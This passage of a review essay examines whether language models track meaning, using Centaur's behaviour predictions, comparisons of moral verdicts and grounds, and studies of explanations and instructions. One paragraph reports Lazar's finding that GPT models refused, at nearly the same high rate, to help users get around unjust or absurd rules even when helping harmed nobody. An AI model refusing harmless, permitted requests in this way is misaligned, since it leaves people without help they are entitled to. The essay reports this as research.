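Centaur could do poorly when it has to produce a whole session by itself, without a real person's past choices to rely on. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested this and found that good predictions often did not carry over to these sessions. In some runs, Centaur never changed its choices after the better option in a game became the worse one without warning. It also failed to reproduce a well-known human pattern in a slot-machine game, where people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this game, and Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people did. The two findings are compatible if Centaur explores a similar amount overall but responds differently to the number of turns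 left.

### Hiding what the participants saw

Oh and Gobet wanted to know which parts of the text these models use, so they divided it into four channels: the instructions (I), the stimuli the participant sees on each trial (S), feedback such as points (F), and the choice history (C). They then distinguished two versions of the critics' suspicion.

History sufficiency means that once you know the choices up to trial t, the other three channels add no information about the choice on trial t + 1. In symbols, this is Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁, …, Cₜ. A model could then ignore those channels without losing accuracy.

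Under format sufficiency, the model can use only the layout of the rest of the text. It might use the recurring pattern of "you see", "you press" and "you get" to locate the choices, without using what the person saw or got. Removing all the surrounding text cannot test this, because that removes the layout as well as the content. Oh and Gobet therefore added the condition that keeps the layout but hides the details. In the tree experiment, for example, a trial becomes "You see a tree", followed by the key the participant pressed and "some points".

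They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change. With k options, guessing scores ln k, so

retention = (ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with full text)

A retention of 1 means nothing was lost, 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative value means it did worse. Centaur's retention in the slot-machine experiment without instructions is (3.40 − 1.95) / (3.40 − 1.82), or about 0.92.

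Oh and Gobet's main results come from eight models that they fine-tuned on Psych-101, all much smaller than Centaur, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Averaged over 27 experiments, retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 when the content of stimuli and feedback was also hidden, and −0.26 when the layout was removed too, leaving only past choices. These three steps accounted for 12.5%, 75.7% and 11.7% of the total loss, respectively. The abstract describes the 75.7% as a share of learned information, but strictly it is a share of the total loss, which is larger than the original advantage over guessing because the models ended up below chance.

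These results rule out past choices alone or the layout alone as a general explanation, because retention would have stayed near 1 if either were enough. However, Oh and Gobet removed the channels cumulatively, so they never hid the stimuli while leaving the full instructions in place. The percentages might differ if they removed the channels in another order.

The averages also make the harm to Centaur's predictions look worse than it usually was. In one experiment, each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. Participants choose between two options, so Oh and Gobet set chance at 0.69. The altered text lists all four keys and hides which pair is on offer. Guessing among four keys scores 1.39, so Centaur's 1.18 is better than guessing, even though it counts as far worse than chance. Hiding the details did remove information here, but much of it may have been about which keys were available.

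Five experiments with strongly negative values, including three of this spaceship type, pull Centaur's average down. Its median retention, calculated from Oh and Gobet's published scores, is about 0.94 without instructions, 0.5 with the details hidden and 0.25 with only past choices. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept about half of its advantage without the details the participant had seen. Past choices and layout are therefore well short of sufficient to explain that advantage, but the critics were right that they matter a good deal.

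Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carries no information. In the other, each offer of money depends on the person's previous answer, so the order matters. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second. This suggests the models do not treat every record as a meaningful sequence, although one experiment of each kind is not much evidence.

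### Using the trials without using the instructions

A model can use the stimuli and feedback but ignore the instructions, just as reader C at the refund desk used the record and ignored the rationale. A retention of 0.84 without instructions could mean that the model makes little use of them, or that it can use them well but can usually recover the same information from the trials. To tell these apart, we need experiments whose instructions include information that isn't obvious from the trials.

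In one of Oh and Gobet's experiments, participants navigate a subway network, and the instructions explain which keys mean north, south, east and west and which one confirms arrival. Centaur scored 1.16 with the full text and 1.46 without the instructions, where lower is better and guessing scores 1.61. Removing the instructions eliminated about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which is hard to explain if Centaur always ignores them.

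But Centaur did better in this experiment, at 1.30, when Oh and Gobet also removed the trial descriptions. Lost information cannot explain this improvement, since the shorter text contains less information. Oh and Gobet saw a similar reversal in a gambling experiment, where Centaur and all eight smaller models predicted better with the details hidden than with only the instructions removed. They suggest that without instructions a model may treat the stimuli as part of a different task. If so, the instructions do affect how the model interprets the trials, but the drop in performance from deleting them is a poor measure of how much the model learned from them, because unfamiliar text can itself worsen predictions.

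A better test would change the meaning of the instructions but keep the trials the same. For example, we could ask one group of people to plant the trees that grow best and another to plant the ones that grow worst, then see whether Centaur predicts the difference in their choices. The early choices would matter most, because after that the participants' previous choices would reveal their goal even without the instructions.

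It would also help to use experiments that were not in the training data, because a model may identify a familiar task from a few trials without needing its description. Oh and Gobet found that a model with only 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur's score on familiar experiments. All fourteen models they fine-tuned beat the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen new ones. They tested the four channels only on familiar experiments, so we know little about how much instructions help when a model has to rely on them.

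### Whether prediction explains cognition

Even if Centaur passed all these tests, many psychologists would deny that it explains how people think. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but reject the claim that Centaur contributes to a theory of cognition. They also tested the model and found, according to the University of Bristol, where Bowers works, that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

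In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and rule things out. No serious theory of memory, for instance, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such data as easily as real data. They also point out that if Centaur had predicted badly, the fault might have been in the training data, the fine-tuning or any of its 70 billion weights, so the failure would not have refuted any idea about the mind. They conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

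Critics also question whether Centaur and people are doing the same task. In one experiment, people see a colour on a screen and must quickly press a key or hold back, while Centaur reads a sentence about the colour. Nobody has given people the text version, so we don't know whether they would respond to it as they do to the screen. *Zenons Demon* goes further and argues that all 160 experiments are the same task for Centaur, finishing a story. This is a fair objection to counting 160 experiments as 160 abilities. We learn less from it about what happens inside the model, because predicting the end of a story about gambling might well involve working out what the gambles are worth.

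Binz and colleagues did look for evidence inside the model, using Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing the spaceship game with new stories. It predicted them better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that this required a separate statistical model for every participant and brain region, and that anything that tracks the task will correlate with the brain activity of someone doing it. Their objection is supported by the original paper's finding that the predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants pressed the keys with their right hands and Centaur is good at predicting which choice they made. If so, the brain result would be another case of Centaur matching people's outputs.

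The Centaur paper best answers the demand for mechanisms with an example of how prediction can help to find them. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. According to its output, people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this description into a formula and compared its fit with Centaur's, using a measure on which lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the formula had missed.

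Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the formula's strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered its score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. Centaur was probably using the ratings, since hiding the details of this experiment worsened its prediction score from 0.06 to 0.74.

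Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and show where existing theories fall short. The explanation in the example is the weighted average, which a psychologist can read and criticise. Centaur was used to show that the earlier formula was incomplete. But the new formula is still a hypothesis about how people decide, because other processes could produce the same choices. Testing it would require evidence about the process itself, such as eye movements or what people say while choosing. Orr and colleagues criticise the Centaur project for omitting such data.

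## Agreeing with human moral verdicts on different grounds

The experiments behind Centaur recorded what people chose but usually not why. Researchers who study moral judgement often ask people for both a verdict and a reason. They can ask a model for both too, and check whether the reasons match as closely as the verdicts.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, did this with 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, an established test. The questions cover everyday wrongdoing, excuses for not doing something, claims to deserve something, choices between outcomes, and character. Three people from a pool of five answered each question, and so did seven language models, three of them leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open ones. For the first three kinds of question, people and models also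 chose their grounds from a fixed list.

The commercial models gave the majority's verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the questions, while pairs of people agreed with each other on 88.1%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than one person's answers. Still, someone who saw only the verdicts would have little reason to think the models judged differently from people.

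The models' grounds look less like people's than their verdicts do. In one question, a driver reminded to pay cash at a toll booth replies that they don't have to because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

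### How much the chosen grounds overlap

For everyday wrongdoing, people and models could tick any of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues compared these choices by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both ticked divided by the number at least one of them ticked. Suppose one person objects to a lie because of harm and truthfulness, and another because of harm and respect. They share one of three principles, so their overlap is 1/3, or about 0.33.

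The table gives the average overlap for principles and the share of matching choices where only one ground was allowed. The column for people and models includes the open models.

| Grounds compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Type of excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
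| Reason for deserving something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Two people overlap by only 0.420 on what makes an act wrong, compared with 0.350 for a person and a model. In all four rows, the figure for a person and a model is between 83% and 89% of the figure for two people, so most of the disagreement would remain if another person replaced the model. The five people came from broadly similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group might have agreed less with one another.

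The remaining gap is probably not just noise, because the commercial models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% of their choices against 18.4%) and promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. The commercial models also agreed with one another about principles much more than people did, so someone who consulted all three would hear a narrower range of reasons than from three people. Matching people's verdicts also did not guarantee matching their grounds. Claude and Gemini matched people's verdicts almost equally well, but Gemini's mix of grounds was considerably further from people's.

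These are stated grounds, and Machidon and colleagues do not claim that they caused the verdicts. The toll-booth result may partly reflect the form, which allowed only one main classification. A person can think both that stealing a car is wrong and that the theft has no bearing on the toll.

Stated grounds can also change while the verdict stays the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning mode off and then on. Depending on the model, turning it on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and changed the ethical theory the model cited in 9% to 19%. This comparison overstates the difference, because models had six theory labels to choose from but only two verdicts. The labels also changed in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when the same settings were run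 again. Much of the change may therefore be random, but a label that changes at random is still a poor guide to what produced a stable verdict.

### The same approval with different motives

Comparing averages avoids some of the problems caused by disagreement between individuals. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6.

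In the first group's version of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation rests on only four averages, so a high value is limited evidence of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated a doctor who kept quiet and one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

People and models rated the doctor's motives differently. People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud and saw a much stronger sense of duty, but no stronger wish to help others (a change of −0.01 points). They also suspected the doctor of more hostility towards the colleague (an increase of 0.66 points). All five models gave higher ratings for the wish to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but their ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. A researcher who used these models in place of participants would correctly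 conclude that people approve of whistleblowers, but would miss that people also suspect them of hostility.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the values that people and models mention when they explain their verdicts. They took 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 human judgements each, and asked each of ten models for as many judgements as people had given. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned and only 35.2% of those people mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

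The study compares a crowd's answers with repeated answers from a few models. One person who had to answer every dilemma 32 times might also rely on the same few values. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model is a poor substitute for a crowd than that a model considers fewer values than an individual does.

### Changing a few words and much of the meaning

Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between moral ratings by GPT-3.5 and by people, which some researchers took as a sign that models could replace participants in psychology experiments. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed morally important facts in scenarios from that study.

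Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing much of the meaning. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. These examples show the average ratings before and after the change:

| Original and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
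| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour; "neighbor" becomes "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners; "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats; "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

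With the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. With the new wording, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B, the model Centaur was made from.

People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded ones, which is how well a rater would do by ignoring the changes. GPT-4o-mini did no better. Centaur and Llama did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios the difference could be chance. On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

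Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar words, not to text with similar meaning. That may be too strong, because some of the new scenarios are very odd. A reader could take "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions warned that surprising words were not errors. In one scenario, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People's ratings of it averaged about 0 with a wide spread, perhaps because they didn't know how to judge it. People also seem to have missed some changes. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to someone who helps a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. The scenario about prisoners is harder to explain in these ways, because its wording is clear and GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed.

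All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2026. The low correlations are evidence that a model can agree almost perfectly with human verdicts without following the meaning, but they are not an estimate of how current models would do.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Haas and colleagues proposed a broader programme of such tests in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, describes the problems they want tests to address.

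Haas and colleagues describe what they call the facsimile problem. In Freire and colleagues' summary, it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes the standard dilemmas and many discussions of them, so Haas and colleagues recommend new questions designed to defeat guessing.

Another problem is that moral judgements depend on many facts at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party but not when told the day. Values also differ between cultures, so even a perfect match with one group's verdicts does not establish competence.

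Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how models respond to relevant changes in a moral dilemma. They started with dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could do some good, such as killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. In different versions, they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the people in danger the decision-maker's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to choose to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

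A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction as the models'. The change of relationship had the largest effect on people (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not guarantee similar shifts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated better with people's for two of the three kinds of change. A correlation over 20 dilemmas can easily be off by 0.4, so this is weak evidence about which model is more human-like. The overall direction of the shifts is firmer evidence, and it suggests that models do not ignore small changes of meaning. But these changes explicitly favour breaking the rule, so they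 are easier to detect than the difference between "shame" and "shave".

In recent tests, models' moral verdicts mostly stayed the same when the changes were irrelevant. Madur also gave the five models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, and each model reached the same verdict on at least nine pairs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that answer labels noticeably biased Claude Opus 5's moral verdicts when its reasoning was off, but that this bias almost disappeared with reasoning at its maximum.

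The evidence about irrelevant detail has also improved. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found in a test with only twelve cases that models did worse relative to people when the cases were full of irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a larger test of whether a model identifies the same moral features when something irrelevant changes. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both projects, describes the outcome in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an overview of his group's research. He reports that irrelevant detail and distracting conversations no longer stopped capable models from picking out the same features across 1,000 cases, although they badly disrupted a very small model. He adds that the test may be too easy to separate the capable models from one another.

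### Considerations that people miss

People's reasons for a moral verdict are a useful point of comparison, but they are not always the best reasons. Counting every difference from them as a fault in the model would be anthropocentric bias. Sometimes a model's answer includes a relevant consideration that people have left out.

The best evidence for this comes from a reanalysis of MoReBench, which tests models on dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In free-form analyses, even the strongest models scored only about 60% to 75% against these lists. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had not. When they gave the models the philosophers' task, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the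 philosophers' points.

Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only one side had made, comparing eleven models with the philosophers on 100 dilemmas. They chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. For instance, the models raised deception or manipulation 185 times when the philosopher hadn't, and the philosophers raised it 23 times when the model hadn't.

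Many of the models' extra points are about how to argue well, such as presenting both sides fairly or admitting uncertainty. Without the two categories that contain most of these, the models have 2,360 points and the philosophers 1,715, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers made slightly more points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878). GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio of the eleven models, also helped decide which points were unique. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* likens having models judge one another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework.

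Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but a generic list of moral concerns might also score well on almost any dilemma. One could check this by scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the philosopher's list for another. If the score stayed near 80%, high coverage would be little evidence that the model had understood the particular case.

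Even with these doubts, the unique points make it likely that models sometimes identify considerations that experts omit. A person making a decision can benefit from a model's list of considerations however the model produced it, because they can judge each point themselves. Relying on the model's verdict is riskier, since the considerations it lists may have played no part in that verdict. Zhu and Lazar say that their results leave open whether models judge for the right reasons. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), current methods for looking inside models can find causal links between internal states in smaller models but cannot confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

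Behaviour can at least show when a consideration has little effect. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked models to help them get around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In control cases, the models had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the refusals to how developers train models to behave, not to a lack of ability. If that is right, a GPT model might be able to explain well why a rule is unjust, even though the injustice has almost no effect on whether it helps.

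## How an explanation can raise accuracy without being understood

When someone gives a model an explanation and its accuracy rises, it is natural to conclude that the model understood the explanation. But a piece of text can help a model in at least six ways, and only one of them requires the model to use the text as its author meant it. Each has a comparison that helps to isolate it:

| Route | How the text could help | Comparison that isolates it |
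|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model works out what the explanation implies about the case | Change the meaning but keep the length, layout and key words |
| Keywords | A word such as "damaged" favours one answer wherever it appears | Keep the words but scramble their order |
| Format | The layout shows what kind of answer to give | Keep the layout but fill it with irrelevant text |
| Extra computation | More text means more processing before the answer | Use blank filler of the same length |
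| Giving away the answer | The text states the answer or makes it obvious | Show the explanation without the case |
| Existing knowledge | The text points to a task the model can already do | Use a task with made-up rules |

An explanation can raise accuracy by giving a language model extra computation, because the model does a certain amount of processing for every piece of text it reads or writes. If the explanation's meaning matters, changing that meaning should remove or reverse the benefit. Any benefit that remains when the explanation is replaced with filler, scrambled words or irrelevant text cannot have come from its meaning. An explanation can help in several ways at once, so one comparison is rarely enough to tell them apart.

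### Explanations as inputs, targets or priors

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, describe three places where an explanation can enter a model's training. They start from a standard formula for judging possible settings of the model's parameters, θ, given inputs X and correct answers Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

The left side is the probability of a setting once the data are in. It is proportional to how well that setting predicts the answers, multiplied by the prior p(θ), which is how strongly we favoured the setting before seeing the data. Training looks for the setting with the highest result. An explanation can play any of three roles:

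- As an input, it joins X, and the model reads it along with the case.
- As a target, it joins Y, and the model learns to produce it as well as the answer.
- As a prior, it changes p(θ), so that training favours models that behave as the explanation recommends.

For an explanation to act as a prior, a function has to turn a sentence like "we refund items that arrive damaged" into a preference for some models over others. Hase and Bansal call this the interpretation function, I, and write p(θ | {e}) = I({e}) for a set of explanations {e}. A person can design this function or a model can learn it, but nobody can simply read a learned function to check that it matches what the explanation's writer meant.

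Two models can use the same information in different ways and give the same answers. Suppose a courier charges £2 per kilogram for standard delivery and £5 per kilogram for express, and a note z is 1 for express parcels and 0 for others. One model could treat z as one more input and compute 2x + 3zx for a parcel of x kilograms. Another could treat z as a statement about which rule applies, set its rate to 2 or 5, and multiply by x. Both models give the same price for every parcel.

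Hase and Bansal cite several studies that trained models to produce human-style explanations along with their answers, none of which found that this made the answers more accurate. They call it surprising and possibly concerning that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how well it does the task.

### Counting 80s and 40s

Hase and Bansal invented a task so that they would know exactly what each explanation meant. The model takes 20 numbers and outputs 1 or 0. In the example they print, the first two numbers are 962 and 1. The other 18 include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s, and the remaining six are irrelevant.

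The explanation for this sequence is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 962 identifies the rule, which compares how often either 80 and 40 or 17 and 27 appear. The 1 that comes next in the sequence means that the first pair applies. There are more 80s than 40s, so the answer is 1.

The other pair is a distractor, but it gives the same answer because there are seven 17s and only two 27s. A model that compared the wrong pair would therefore be right about this sequence and would appear to have followed the explanation. Changing both 80s to 40s would expose the mistake, because the correct answer would become 0 but the model would still answer 1.

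Hase and Bansal built this check into their data by making the distractor agree with the correct pair only half the time, so a model that always counted the wrong pair would be 50% accurate. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 5,000 sequences, ten for each of 500 rules. A second model searched the explanations of other training sequences and supplied those that seemed relevant. Accuracy was above 95% with these explanations, and about 98% in the best set-up, compared with below 65% without them. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%.

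In this experiment, explanations helped because of their content. The model must have combined the explanation with the selector to find the right pair, at least for sequences like those in the test. But it learned to do this from thousands of sequences with correct answers, without any description of what the five numbers in an explanation meant.

The benefit also depended on what the model could learn from the examples alone. When there were only a few rules, and therefore many more examples of each, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as it did when given the relevant numbers. Explanations were unnecessary in that case, so the result alone does not show that the model could not use them.

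### Choosing between two features that go together

People often give explanations to settle which of two things matters. In ordinary refund cases, for example, the item's condition and the word "damaged" point to the same decision. A new employee who was told to go by the condition would know what to do when the two conflicted. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations could show their model which of two things matters.

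In some training sets, the correct pair and the distractor always gave the same answer, so the model could not tell from the answers alone which pair to count. In others, they agreed half the time. The explanation contained either both pairs, as before, or only the correct pair. The test sequences were the same throughout, and the two pairs agreed in half of them.

| Explanation contains | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
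|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | Above 99% | About 75% |
| Only the pair to count | About 75% | About 75% |

The model succeeded in only one of the four settings. Hase and Bansal suggest that in the others it answered 1 whenever either pair would give 1. This rule is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they disagree, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Other rules, such as always counting the first pair, would also score 75%. The score therefore shows that the model didn't reliably pick the correct pair, but it doesn't show what the model did instead.

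The bottom-left failure is the oddest. The explanation contained exactly the two numbers that mattered, and a person would find it easier to use than the longer list. But the model's input simply had two more numbers at the end of a sequence. Adding one of each does not change which of the two is more common, and nothing except a separator marked them as an instruction. Hase and Bansal comment that "we risk anthropomorphizing the model whenever we suppose its interpretation matches our own."

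The right-hand column illustrates a more general problem. Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation can help a model choose between two equally predictive features only if the model can already interpret the explanation. If the model has to learn this from its training data, the data must include cases in which the two features predict different answers. Those cases already help to show which feature matters, so an explanation is least able to help when the data lack them, which is when people most want its help.

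A model can escape this circle by learning to interpret explanations somewhere else. Hase and Bansal expected large language models to learn this in their general training on text, and pointed to GPT-3's ability to infer a new task from a description. A current model would very probably follow an instruction to compare 80s with 40s, so the experiment is a poor guide to what today's models can do with plain instructions.

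### Explanations written by people

Hase and Bansal also tried their method on three real datasets. The task in e-SNLI, which contains over half a million explanations, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The task in TACRED and SemEval is to identify how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. In nine comparisons, retrieved explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The margins of error were between about 0.7 and 2.3 points, so a small benefit is possible. By contrast, doubling the TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by about 1.3 points without explanations.

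The researchers could only speculate about why the method failed. One of their conditions for success is that an explanation of one case must be useful for others. The counting task met this condition by design. In e-SNLI, an annotator explained why a sentence about a baby playing with a guitar did not show whether the baby was blonde by writing, "Not all babies are blonde." This is a good explanation, but it is hard to see how it would help with a sentence about anything else.

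Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided giving the model the explanation written for the case itself, because people's explanations often reveal the answer. Someone would also have to write an explanation for every new case, and a person who can explain the answer usually knows it already. People's work in answering the questions could then be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained a model called T5 on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers. Accuracy was 57.2% without explanations and 98.9% when the input included each question's own explanation. It was 51.3% when the model had to produce the explanation as well as the answer. Yao and colleagues interpret the jump to 98.9% as a sign of how helpful the explanations are.

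Leakage is at least as likely a reason. Each ECQA explanation combines sentences about all five options, so a reader could often find the right answer by looking for the option the text supports. Other results fit this reading. Yao and colleagues found that using more of the training data hardly improved the model that received explanations, and they inferred that training was not teaching it new knowledge. Learning where to find the answer in a text might well take few examples. The model also did worse than an ordinary one when they removed the explanations, so it had come to rely on them.

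Leakage and meaning are not always easy to separate. A reader who knows the rule can get the answer from "There are more 80s than 40s", but only by understanding the sentence. It is a mistake to credit the model with judging the case when the explanation already contains the judgment. Researchers have developed ways to measure how much an explanation leaks, but the difference between 57.2% and 98.9% does not measure it.

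A rationale can also consist of the parts of a text that a person marks as relevant. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a model only the marked words. A model trained on such shortened text reached nearly 100% accuracy on e-SNLI, a result they attribute "probably" to label leakage. The annotators' instructions for marking words depended on the answer, so the choice of words could itself be a clue to the answer.

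Carton and colleagues had a more convincing result on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test. Their model was trained only on full passages, so it had no chance to learn any clues in how people had marked the important sentences. It scored 68% on full passages and 74% on the marked sentences alone. In one passage, a girl called Susan invites her five friends to a party, and most of the text is about which of them can come. The model got the number of friends wrong when it used words it had selected itself, but right when it was given only the words that people had marked.

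The model didn't have to interpret the rationale for its accuracy to improve, because the annotators decided what was relevant and the researchers removed the rest. The improvement shows that the annotators had marked useful sentences and that other sentences could reduce the model's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the model could have used the advice "look at how many friends she called" if it had received the whole passage.

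### Instructions for the wrong task

Instructions can also help without being followed. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. They put more than 30 texts around the pairs. Some described the task properly, as in "Are we justified in saying that…?" Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Still others contained irrelevant remarks, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes for more than a few seconds makes the stock too strong.

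After a small number of training examples, models did about as well with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. They did much worse with no added text, so the text was affecting their answers. The effects of misleading instructions varied between models. Without any examples, T0++, a model trained to follow many kinds of instruction, was right 78% of the time both when the instruction was correct and when the question was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that correctly answered that question would have said yes every time and scored only 52.7%.

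The models' accuracy depended more on the usual meanings of the answer words than on the instructions. With 32 training examples, one model's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when the answers were swapped, so that "yes" meant the sentence did not follow and "no" meant it did. Webson and Pavlick also found that a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers often worked better than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

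Webson and Pavlick took these results as evidence that models do not understand instructions as people do, but they had not tested their assumption that people would do badly when the instructions were irrelevant. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that it was wrong. When the text between two sentences was a complaint about Middle English grammar, people still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and they were right 79% of the time. Four models scored between 67% and 83%. Because people also succeed with irrelevant text, the models' success with it is not evidence that they process text differently from people.

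People and models differed mainly in how they handled misleading instructions. For these, the researchers chose only sentence pairs for which the two tasks had opposite answers. For example, one passage said that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the question was whether it shared many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, because it does, but anyone who judged whether the sentence follows from the passage would say no.

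People generally did the task they were given. Most of the models tended to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, whatever they were asked. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied a lot between instructions. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, people always answered that question, while GPT-4 and T0++ always judged whether one followed from the other. There were only five sentence pairs for each misleading instruction, and all these models are from 2023 or earlier. The design is more valuable than the scores because each answer shows which task the person or model was doing.

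### Worked examples with the wrong answers

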